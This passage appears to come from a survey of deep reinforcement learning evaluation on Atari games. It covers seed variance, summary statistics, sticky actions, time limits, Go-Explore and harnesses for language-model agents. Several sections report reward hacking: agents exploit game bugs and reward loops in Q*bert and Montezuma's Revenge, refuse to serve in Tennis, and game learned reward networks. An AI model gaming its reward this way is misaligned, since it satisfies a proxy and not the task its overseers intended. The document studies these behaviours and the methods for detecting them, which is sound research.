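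Huang and colleagues chose unusually long stretches and small batches to magnify the effect, and they showed it for only one task. Still, a slower computer could have the same effect as the pause, so a faithful rerun on other hardware may give different results.

They removed this source of variation by making the actors and the learner wait for each other. While the learner uses data from network 1 to produce network 2, the actors collect another batch with network 1. The learner then uses that batch to turn network 2 into network 3, while the actors play with network 2. From then on, the learner always works with data from the second-latest network, however fast the computer is. On 57 Atari games, agents trained this way matched the scores of an existing IMPALA program.

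### Comparing algorithms from a handful of runs

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 games in which each agent gets only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most papers that used it reported three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on every game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from these results to see what a team with fewer runs might have reported.

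The median score over the games, which was the usual summary at the time, varied so much between runs that a reliable estimate needed 50 to 100 of them. Some published rankings did not hold up. An algorithm called DER may be better than its competitor OTR, although the published scores suggested the opposite. Another algorithm, CURL, had appeared to beat DER partly because its developers reported the highest score reached in training rather than the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far higher than CURL's published one.

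They recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number and calculating it with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws as many runs as the researchers have, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the summary score for this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these scores. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

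They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the runs, as the summary score. Suppose eight runs score 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 200. The mean is 298 ÷ 8 = 37.25, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The IQM leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, giving (13 + 14 + 15 + 16) ÷ 4 = 14.5.

Here the IQM describes a typical run much better than the mean does. The median is also 14.5, but it depends only on the two middle scores, so it generally varies more between sets of runs. This makes the IQM a sound choice for comparing algorithms. For finding unintended behaviour, however, the run that scored 200 is the first one to watch, because that agent may have found an exploit. The IQM doesn't show how unusual this run is, since it would still be 14.5 if the run had scored 20.

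With so few runs on one game, the outlier affects the interval more than it affects the IQM. In about 7% of the bootstrap samples, the score of 200 appears three or more times. The IQM leaves out only two of these copies, so at least one enters the average, and the upper end of the 95% interval rises above 60. The stratified bootstrap works better over a set of games, where a single run has less influence.

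Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example, this curve would keep the outlier visible by showing that one run in eight scored above 100. In their analysis of longer Atari experiments, two algorithms reached more than 50 times the human reference score in the game James Bond, which raised their means. This distortion needs correcting when algorithms are compared, but such high scores may also point to a loophole.

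An exploit that most of the agents find will still affect the interquartile mean (IQM), and one that earns an ordinary score won't stand out in any summary.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

If a share p of all seeds leads to a certain behaviour, the probability that at least one of n independent runs shows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 20%, five runs give 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A team that trains five agents will therefore miss the behaviour about a third of the time. To reach 95%, it needs 14 runs. The number rises quickly for rarer behaviours:

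| Share of seeds that show the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The same formula also gives an upper limit when no agent shows the behaviour. If the true share were 45%, the probability that none of five agents would show it is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. After five agents without the behaviour, shares of up to about 45% therefore remain plausible at the 95% level. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, uses this calculation for eight training runs without a success and gives an upper limit of 36.9%. That figure comes from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, while the one-sided version used here would give 31%.

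Matthew Rahtz's single success in three runs, described in the previous section, is consistent with an even wider range of true success rates, from about 1% to 91% by the two-sided method.

Playing more games with one agent doesn't replace training more agents, because an agent that hasn't learned an exploit won't show it however many games it plays. Even an agent that has learned one may not use it every time. Suppose 20% of seeds produce agents that learn an exploit, and those agents use it in one game out of ten. A team that trains 14 agents and watches 29 games of each, 406 in total, has just under a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, assuming the observers recognize it.

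### Newer results and current practice

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much of the variation comes from training and how much from testing. He trained two kinds of agent, one with a memory and one without, to fetch a red ball in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each kind. He then tested every saved network three more times. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in final success. Reducing each run to a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task raised the number of pairs needed to about a hundred.

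The verdict depended on whether the agent reached a threshold success rate, usually 75%, in two successive tests of 32 games. If an agent's true success rate is 75%, the result of one test has a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points, so passing often depends on luck. Reveron-Fonseca attributed 76% of the variation in the verdicts to the tests rather than the agents. A researcher who classifies agents as "exploits the bug" or "does not" has the same problem if some agents exploit it only occasionally. Replaying saved agents reduces this kind of error.

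A well-measured difference can have an unexpected cause. The agents with memory had a 25-point advantage, but most of it came from keeping track of time, not from remembering the grid. This helped because episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward for the ball fell as time passed. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the current step number to an equally large network without memory, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory on new maps.

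The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the difference a team wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds for each method, and a gain of 2 points about a hundred. This is because a gain 2.5 times smaller requires 2.5², or 6.25, times as many seeds. The guide warns against using the fluctuations within a single run for this calculation, because they do not measure the variation between seeds.

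Results do not vary this much on every task. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports that the success rates of agents that learned to reach goals from stored data had average variances between 0.001 and 0.006, or standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points. These agents did not collect their own data during training, which may be why small early differences did not grow as they did in Breakout.

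Some theorists have tried to limit the variation itself. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call an algorithm k-list replicable if each run returns, with high probability, one of the same k good policies. Ordinary algorithms can return an enormous number of policies, because a tiny error can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values. Zhang and colleagues' method treats such actions as tied and chooses between them in a fixed order.

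For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that a list whose length grows in proportion to S²AH² is enough. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁶⁰, while S²AH² is only 40,000. The proof covers only problems small enough for a program to list every state, and an Atari game has far too many. If a similar guarantee held for games, researchers could in principle examine every policy that training might produce.

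Current papers still rely on few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that three to ten were common, and recent work remains in that range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests Atari agents on altered games, reports the IQM over three trained agents with 30 games each. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses five seeds for each of four algorithms and treats all 20 agents as having different playing styles. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports ten. The last column below applies the formula for rare behaviours to these numbers:

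| Source | Runs per setting | Chance of including a behaviour that 20% of seeds show |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, main Atari tests | 3 | 49% |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* | 3 | 49% |
| Hundal and colleagues | 5 | 67% |
| *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* | 5 | 67% |
| *CRAX* | 10 | 89% |

CRAX trained agents with 20 seeds to see how uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. That may be true for estimating an average score, but if one seed in five produces a certain behaviour, training ten agents instead of five cuts the risk of missing it from 33% to 11%.

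## Testing the same algorithms under different conditions

Training more agents reduces the influence of chance, but their scores may all depend on the same quirk of the test environment. To check for this, researchers keep the algorithm the same and change the conditions, for example by adding randomness to the game or letting it run longer. Most of these studies use the ALE, where changing the settings can alter a score about as much as improving the algorithm does.

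### How an agent can score without looking at the screen

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the ALE originally started every game from the same state. As a result, in almost all games the same sequence of joystick movements produced the same screens and score each time. An agent could find one good sequence and repeat it without using what was on the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how well this works with a deliberately crude method called the Brute. It stores its past games as a tree, where each point represents the exact sequence of actions and screens since the start. After every game, it works back from the end and records the best total score that any known continuation has reached from each point. It then replays the best path, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better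 one.

Suppose the Brute's best game so far earned 500 points. If a random action at step 300 leads to a total of 600, the new path replaces the old one from that step on. If it leads to 400, the Brute goes back to the old path. One try is enough to judge a path because the game will respond the same way to the same actions.

In an earlier test with a different scoring procedure, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN on five games, with and without sticky actions, the setting that randomly repeats the previous action. They trained both methods for 50 million frames under each condition and averaged the last 100 games of training:

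| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most. The Brute's failure in Freeway shows that a good sequence of actions can be hard to find even in a deterministic game.

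At least one widely advertised result relied on the same property. Irpan (2018) recalls an agent from 2017 that reached a million points in Ms. Pac-Man, against a human high score of 266,330. Whenever the agent completed a level, its program saved the moves and replayed them on later visits to that level. Without the saved moves, it scored about 25,000.

### Ways of adding randomness

DQN's developers began each test game with a random number of idle steps, or "no-ops", commonly up to 30. Machado and colleagues consider this a weak safeguard because the game is still deterministic after the idle steps. A program could succeed by memorizing one sequence of actions for each of the 31 possible starts. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

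Other researchers used human starts, in which the agent takes over at a random point in a recorded human game. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but the game is still deterministic after that point, and scores are harder to compare. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can't score the 21 points possible in a full game.

Randomness can also continue throughout the game. One method replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones, but in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can make the player fall and lose a life. OpenAI's Gym instead repeated each action for a random number of frames, during which the agent could not react.

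Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions with a probability of 25%, in training as well as testing. The ALE randomly decides whether to repeat the previous action on every frame, even while frame skipping holds the agent's decision fixed. Repetition has an effect only when the agent switches to a new action, which then starts on time 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and two frames late about 5% of the time.

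A memorized sequence therefore plays out exactly only if every switch happens on time. The probability of that is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, for a sequence with 10 switches and 0.3% for one with 20. Machado and colleagues let their agents decide once every five frames, or 12 times a second, so a sequence that switched at every decision would have a 0.3% chance of playing out exactly for its first 1.7 seconds.

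If the program made its random draw once per decision instead of once per frame, the chance of an exact replay would be the same, but each delay would last at least five frames. With a draw on every frame, the average delay is a third of a frame, so an agent that watches the screen can usually adjust. In Q\*bert, the agent can also release the joystick before it reaches the edge of the pyramid, and the old move will probably stop in time.

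The paper's formula for the delay has two terms swapped, so anyone rebuilding this setting from the paper would need to correct it. The probability of a delay of exactly k frames is 0.25ᵏ × 0.75. The printed version, 0.75ᵏ × 0.25, would give the new action only a 25% chance of starting on time.

Sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that do react to the screen. Machado and colleagues found that DQN and a simpler learning method scored lower in Breakout, Gopher and Pong than in earlier publications. Nagarajan and colleagues' agents also did much worse in Breakout with sticky actions. However, other settings also changed in both comparisons.

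### World records, lives and action sets

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, added further rules and called the result SABER, a standard procedure for training and testing agents on Atari games. They applied it to Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN and was then among the strongest. The main differences between the three sets of conditions are:

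| Setting | Rainbow as published | Machado and colleagues | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | No | 25% | 25% |
| A training episode ends | When the agent loses a life | When the game is over | When the game is over |
| Available actions | Only those with an effect in the game | All 18 | All 18 |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without reward |
| Reported score | Best agent found during training | Average of the last 100 training games | Average of the last 100 training games |

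Toromanoff and colleagues also replaced the usual human reference with world records, which were available for 58 of the 61 games. On the human-normalized scale, where 100% is the original human tester's score, the median world record is about 4,400%. Suppose that in one game random play scores 0, the tester scored 1,000 and the record is 44,000. An agent that scores 2,000 would seem superhuman at 200% of the tester's score, but it would reach only 4.5% of the record.

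Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% on the world-record scale. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under Machado and colleagues' rules, but with the original 30-minute limit, the median fell to 2.61% and the number of games in which it beat the record fell from two to one. That drop of 1.59 percentage points in the median is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. A researcher who compared a new agent with an old one trained under different rules could therefore mistake the effect of the rules for an improvement in the agent.

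The experiment does not show which rule caused the drop, because several changed at once. Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own version of Rainbow, which they had checked against the original on only some games, and trained it with a single seed on most games. On the 14 games where they used five seeds, the median across games varied by only about 0.2 percentage points from seed to seed. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but differences between their version and the original could have contributed.

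Ending a training episode at each lost life gives the agent information about the particular game. This raises scores in some games and lowers them in others, and Machado and colleagues advise against it. But if episodes continue after a lost life, an agent that has not yet learned to press the fire button to resume play may wait a long time and fill its memory with steps it learns nothing from. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, using the full set of 18 actions probably makes the fire button harder to find.

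The smaller action sets cause a different problem, because for some games the list of useful actions differs between versions of the standard Atari software. Toromanoff and colleagues cite a programmer who had trouble matching DeepMind's Breakout score because of such a difference. Two people can request "the useful actions" for the same game and still train agents with different controls, which cannot happen if both use all 18 actions.

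### Scores that grow with the clock

In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. It scores about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in 5. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports that the default limit in OpenAI's Gym was 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes. The same agent would score about 22 times as many points in that time as in 5 minutes. Someone who tests an agent in Gym and compares its score with one from a paper that used a shorter limit may see a large improvement that comes only from the extra time.

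The paper that introduced PPO reported a score of 2,311,815 on Atlantis, the highest in the literature at the time. Toromanoff and colleagues considered it almost certainly wrong, because it seemed impossible to earn so many points in 30 minutes. But when Hundal and colleagues compared PPO libraries, OpenAI's Baselines averaged nearly as many points in tests where games could run longer than 30 minutes. The published score may be a correct count from games that ran too long to be compared with other results. C51's developers made the same mistake with that agent and later published a correction.

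A time limit can also hide differences between agents. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, three strong agents had almost identical published scores because all of them were still playing when time ran out. The limit also makes comparisons with world records unfair to agents, since people set those records over several hours.

Toromanoff and colleagues therefore wanted no time limit, but found that some games never ended. In Battle Zone, a bug regularly left the game stuck, and even 20 hours of random actions brought neither a reward nor a game over. So they ended a game after five minutes without a reward, which stops stuck games but lets a successful agent continue. Under otherwise identical rules, Rainbow's median score rose from 2.35% with a 5-minute limit to 2.61% with a 30-minute limit and 2.83% with no limit. It beat the world record in zero, one and three games respectively.

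Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, do not stop an agent from collecting small rewards over and over. Toromanoff and colleagues trained an agent with sticky actions on Bank Heist and saw it take the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. Random repetition defeats a memorized sequence, but an agent that watches the screen can continue such a loop after a delay.

### Go-Explore and the use of determinism in training

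In November 2018, a team at Uber AI Labs announced that it had solved Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported an average of over 400,000 points and a best score of over 2 million. The previous best method averaged 11,347, and the human world record was 1,219,200.

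Go-Explore begins with a search that uses no neural network. The program shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey and groups screens that then look identical into one location, or "cell". It picks a visited cell, restores the emulator to the saved state, and takes random actions. It saves every new cell and every better route to an old one. The highest-scoring version defined cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held, all of which the program read from the screen.

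The search produces sequences of actions that work only in a deterministic game. A second stage trains a network to imitate them while the game starts with a random number of idle steps. Training starts with the agent near the end of a successful sequence, and the program moves the starting point back as the agent improves. This again requires restoring saved states.

Irpan responded the next day with two main criticisms. The first was that Go-Explore had been tested only with idle steps at the start, while the previous best method had worked with sticky actions. He expected that the team could fix this by repeating the second stage with sticky actions. His more serious objection was that Go-Explore restored saved states and relied on a deterministic game during training, which the previous best method could not do. In his view, Go-Explore had solved a different problem from the one that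 made the benchmark interesting.

Lehman and colleagues replied that they had not known of the shift to sticky actions, and in December they added new results for Montezuma's Revenge:

| Training and test | Cells from shrunken screens | Cells from position, room, level and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Idle steps in training and test | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
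| Second stage repeated with sticky actions, then tested with them | 33,836 | 281,264 |

(Their post reverses the two figures in the middle row, apparently by mistake.) Sticky actions reduced the original networks' scores by 45% and 85%, so the first test was clearly too easy. But after retraining, both versions still scored far above the previous best of 11,347, which answers the criticism of the test conditions.

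Lehman and colleagues argued that the final agent should cope with randomness but need not be trained with it. They pointed out that engineers often train robots in simulators, and can make nearly any simulator deterministic and save its state. If the finished robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, they argued, it should not matter how it learned to do so. They accepted that some agents must learn directly in the real world, and proposed separate benchmarks for training with and without randomness. They acknowledged that the earlier method still held the record for training with randomness.

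Irpan doubted that a solution from a deterministic game can always be made robust. He imagined an archery task with a tiny target worth 100 points and a larger one worth 50. In still air, a search will choose the tiny target. Suppose that in gusty wind the archer hits the tiny target 10% of the time and the larger one 90%. Shots at the tiny target would then average 10 points and shots at the larger one 45, but the second stage would still train the agent to imitate shots at the tiny one.

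Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) stated in *Go-Explore*, the full paper on the method, that their claims assume deterministic training is allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues instead required the same conditions in training and testing, which they considered closer to realistic tasks.

The team's 2021 paper provided the missing test with a new variant, in which a network learns to travel back to a chosen cell. Because the program no longer restores saved states, the game can be random throughout training. This variant averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, where the best earlier result with sticky actions was zero. Ecoffet and colleagues conceded that lucky sequences may be impossible to repeat in a random environment, as in the archery example, but reported that this was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

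The variant shows that Go-Explore's central idea, returning to a promising place before exploring further, does not depend on a deterministic game. In the same paper, the version that restores saved states averaged 1,731,645 points, almost 18 times the new variant's score. This difference does not measure how much determinism contributed to the original scores, because the two versions were trained differently and the new variant was still improving when its training ended. Both used cells based on position, room, level and keys, information about the game that the earlier record holder did not have.

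By then, Ecoffet and colleagues had adopted the stricter test themselves. They excluded results obtained without sticky actions from their list of the best previous scores. They also criticized the rival agent Agent57, which had beaten the human reference on all the standard Atari games, because its developers had tested it under mostly deterministic conditions.

### The same problem with language-model agents

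The scores of agents built on language models also depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It cannot return to an earlier state or try several continuations in parallel, so it cannot use Go-Explore's method of restoring saved states. The official score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need.

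A language model needs software called a harness to play these games. The harness passes observations to the model and carries out its actions, and may also provide tools and manage the record of earlier play. In *Workspace Optimization*, Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a language model with fixed weights writes a program that predicts the game's next screen. When a prediction fails, the model corrects the program and checks it against earlier moves.

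On the 25 public games, this system scored 38.4%, compared with 36% for the best earlier system under the same rules, and used 31% fewer actions. The 38.4% is the average of two runs and the 36% comes from a single run, so the 2.4 percentage point gain could be due to chance.

Unlike an Atari time limit, a harness of this kind does part of the playing, so the score measures the model and the harness together. To compare models, researchers have to give them all the same help. Someone who wants to know how well the complete system can play has good reason to include the harness, just as Lehman and colleagues cared about the finished robot and not about how it had learned.

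## Watching agents play: exploits of scores, bugs and learned rewards

Sticky actions and sensible time limits prevent some exploits, but even under these conditions an agent can earn most of its points by repeating a loop or exploiting a bug. Researchers can seldom tell this from the score alone. They have usually discovered it by watching the agent play, and then had to work out whether the agent, the game or the emulator was responsible.

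### Two unusual ways to score in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, and reaches the next level when all of them have changed. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes two other ways of collecting points, which the researchers came across while comparing two training methods. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2017 that an evolution strategy, which improves a network by random variation and selection, could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. To test whether a much simpler evolution strategy from the 1970s would do as well, Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran both methods on eight games. They rebuilt OpenAI's method with advice from one of its developers, because OpenAI had released no code for its Atari experiments.

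The older method starts from a network with random weights. In each round, the program makes 798 copies, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and has every copy play one game. It ranks the copies by score, takes the best 50, and shifts the original weights by a weighted average of their noise. The copy in place i has the weight

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) ÷ 47.6,

where dividing by 47.6 makes the 50 weights add up to 1. The best copy contributes about 8.2% of the shift and the fiftieth about 0.02%. Only the ranking matters, so a copy that leads by a million points has no more influence than one that leads by ten.

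Two of their settings made unusual strategies easier to find. They let training games continue after a lost life so that the method could learn strategies that span several lives, and they did not clip the rewards.

In one solution, the agent gathers some points and then stops completing the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows, and both die. Killing the enemy earns enough points for a new life, so the agent repeats the cycle. The 2015 version of DQN would have had trouble learning this. It treats a lost life as the end of the episode, so points earned afterwards don't raise its estimate of the jump's value, and reward clipping makes killing an enemy worth no more than changing one cube.

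In the other solution, the agent completes the first level and then jumps from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The cubes start to blink, the game does not move on to the second level, and the score climbs to nearly a million within the limit of 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes of play.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with each method and had every finished network play 30 games, each starting with a random number of idle steps. The mean scores in Q\*bert, with standard deviations, were:

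| Network | Method from the 1970s | Rebuilt OpenAI method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 (± 433,050) | 12,775 (± 0) |
| Middle | 16,673 (± 6) | 5,075 (± 0) |
| Worst | 5,137 (± 4,094) | 4,300 (± 0) |

The best network's scores vary so widely because it did not always trigger the bug. In 22 of its 30 games it got a low score. If it scored about 6,000 points in each of those games and about 970,000 in each of the other eight, the mean would be 263,000 and the standard deviation 434,000, close to the published figures. So in a typical game, the record-breaking network probably scored less than half as much as the middle one, which got nearly the same score every time.

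Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they do not know why the game fails to advance, and nobody seems to have published an explanation since. The fault could be in the original game or in the emulator that runs it.

Some of the odd behaviour they saw was not an exploit. In Seaquest, most of the evolved agents dived to the bottom of the sea, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. They had settled for a poor strategy that was easy to find. The six networks' average scores ranged from about 950 to 2,850 points, compared with 5,286 for DeepMind's DQN. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the mother ship, a valuable target that occasionally crosses the top of the screen, every time it appeared. This is a sensible response to unclipped rewards, although it sometimes came at the expense of the main task.

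### Montezuma's Revenge: a reappearing key and two reward loops

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms, avoids traps, collects keys and jewels, and uses the keys to open doors. Random play earns points only about once in half a million steps. Methods that search this game thoroughly have found several ways to score that their developers did not know about.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, introduced the backward training method that Go-Explore's second stage uses. They recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. During training, the program moved the agent's starting point earlier in the recording whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recorded score for the rest of the game. The program compared only scores,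 so the agent could play differently from the recording.

The agent reached 74,500 points in about 12 minutes. Most of its play resembled the recording, but it picked up more diamonds, and at one point it used a key that had reappeared and continued by a different route. Salimans and Chen had not known that this key comes back after enough time. They place the moment at 4:25 in a double-speed video, almost nine minutes into the game, which is later than most people would watch just to get an impression of the agent.

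Training took 128 graphics processors two weeks, and Salimans and Chen could not afford to repeat it, so nobody knows whether other seeds would have led to the same discovery. The finished agent was also fragile. It averaged about 10,000 points with sticky actions and about 8,400 with 1% random actions, so it may seldom have reached the reappearing key in either case.

Some later agents used the key far more. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report that several of their highest-scoring agents moved back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key returned, which was sometimes faster than fetching keys from distant rooms. The average score over ten training experiments was 196,312, and the best was 263,111. They attribute these scores partly to this behaviour.

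Their method also found a loop that, they write, nobody had documented before. It relies on a bug in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. The agent hangs on the rope on the right, jumps to the left, and touches the platform where the skull rolls. If the agent is carrying a key, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward, presumably the one for opening a door. It can then return to the first room, wait for the key to reappear, and repeat the process to collect an unlimited number of undeserved rewards.

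Such a loop is especially harmful because of how the search works. The program runs 128 copies of the game in four groups, and each copy plays short stretches of mostly repeated random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the "winner", the surviving copy with the highest score in its group. The program considers how unfamiliar the screen looks only to break ties. If one copy earns a few hundred points from the bug while another reaches a new room without scoring, the first copy wins, and the program soon starts the whole group from its position. At the start of the next round, any group with a lower score than the overall winner also moves there. All 128 copies could therefore end up in the loop, and the search would never leave the level.

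Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a filter that runs whenever a copy receives a positive reward. It first compares a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with stored images of the middle room. If the patch matches, the filter checks the last four frames for a sudden change around the rope, which indicates the jump. If both checks succeed, the program treats the copy as dead and replaces it with a duplicate of the winner, so the reward is discarded before it can affect the search.

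They describe this filter only for the search. The second stage, which trained the agents that produced the final scores, used the game's ordinary rewards without the additional signals from the search. The recordings the agents trained on should have been free of the bug, but the agents could in principle have found it again.

In a different loop, an agent in the treasure room can repeat a certain sequence of actions to collect 1,000-point rewards indefinitely without going on to the next level. Mhammedi and Cohan call this exploit well known. Their test program discards the whole game if it finds 30 or more rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row. An agent could still collect up to 29,000 points this way and have the game counted, and a loop that included a reward of another size would escape the filter.

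If Mhammedi and Cohan had not discarded games in which the agent got stuck in the treasure room, the exploit could also have affected which agent they reported. They tested the network repeatedly during training, with ten games each time, and kept the version with the best average. A single two-million-point game in the treasure room would raise a ten-game average by 200,000, more than the average score they reported. Discarding these games solves that problem, but the published average then covers only games in which the agent did not get stuck there. They do not say how many games they discarded, so readers cannot tell how common the behaviour was.

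### When the emulator misreads a good score

The ALE itself also caused errors in the reward. It calculates the reward from the change in the score, but the score in Montezuma's Revenge has six digits and returns to zero after 999,999. If an agent with 999,000 points takes a jewel worth 1,000, the score becomes 000000 and the ALE reports a reward of −999,000 instead of +1,000. An agent trained on these rewards would do best to stop scoring just below a million, and an observer who saw only its movements might think it had learned to give up.

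Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed Go-Explore, fixed this bug because it kept every score below one million, and so below the human world record. With the bug fixed and no time limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points in 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play. That is 3.2 points per frame, compared with 4.3 in games with the normal limit, so the agent seems to have kept scoring at a similar pace. There is no sign in the long games of a new, much faster exploit.

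The same ceiling may have affected other games. In the search stage of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues recorded average best scores between 996,220 and 999,999 in eight games, including Asterix, Frostbite and Video Pinball. Eight unrelated games are unlikely to all stop just below a million unless something in the software prevented higher scores. Q\*bert is one of them, with 999,975 points, about 74 times the human reference score. The search may have found the blinking cubes, the loop with the enemy or an ordinary way to survive for a long time, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

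Ecoffet and colleagues also had to work around an ALE bug related to losing the last life in Montezuma's Revenge. For the variant of Go-Explore that returns to earlier places by itself, they ended the episode whenever the agent died. This avoided the bug but changed the task, because an agent trained this way cannot learn to sacrifice a life for a later gain, which the Q\*bert agent learned to do.

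### Standing still in Tennis and Battle Zone

In the Atari game Tennis, an agent can avoid losing by never serving. The score is the difference between the points won by the two players and ranges from −24 to 24. An untrained agent loses almost every point, so it can expect negative rewards if it serves. Not serving keeps the score at zero, and an agent may learn to do this long before it learns to return the ball.

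An agent that never serves in Tennis scores zero, which is higher than the human reference score of −8 that Ecoffet and colleagues list. If random play scores −24, the agent's human-normalized score is (0 + 24) ÷ (−8 + 24), or 150%. A researcher who sees only this percentage would wrongly conclude that the agent plays better than the human tester.

Play can also halt in Battle Zone, a tank game, but the hang that Toromanoff and colleagues found has a different cause. The agent's choice of actions probably did not keep the game stuck, since 20 hours of random actions could not restart it.

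The same test gives the opposite result in Tennis. Half of the 18 actions include the fire button, which serves the ball. If a researcher takes over from a motionless agent and chooses actions at random, the chance of not pressing the button in 20 decisions is about one in a million, so the game would almost certainly resume. This would show that the agent's actions had been holding it up.

That still leaves open whether the Tennis agent learned to avoid serving or relied on a training program that pressed the button for it. To find out, the researcher can turn on the automatic serve and watch the agent play. It should start to play normally if it trained with the automatic serve, but if it learned to avoid serving, it will probably lose because it has had little practice at returning the ball.

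### Exploits of learned rewards

An agent trained on a reward that a network has learned from human judgements can also exploit the network's mistakes. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), which Matthew Rahtz later reproduced, includes an early example. People normally judged clips throughout training, but in one comparison they gave all their judgements at the start. In Pong, this sometimes led to an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

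The likely reason is that an untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point. The people judging its clips could teach the reward network that missing the ball is bad, but they saw few points won, so the network learned only part of the task. If people had also judged later clips, they would have seen the endless rallies and could have marked them down.

A normalization error that adds a constant to every reward, like the one discussed with Rahtz's rebuild, could produce the same rallies. A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by recording the learned reward at every step. If the error is the cause, the reward stays positive even while the ball is out of play. If the network has learned only half of the task, the reward drops when the agent misses the ball but hardly changes when the opponent misses.

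Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, deliberately looked for such failures. They froze trained reward networks and used them to train new agents. Some of these agents found behaviour that earned high reward from the network but none from the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent waited at the top of a ladder. In Private Eye, a detective game, an agent paced back and forth below a window.

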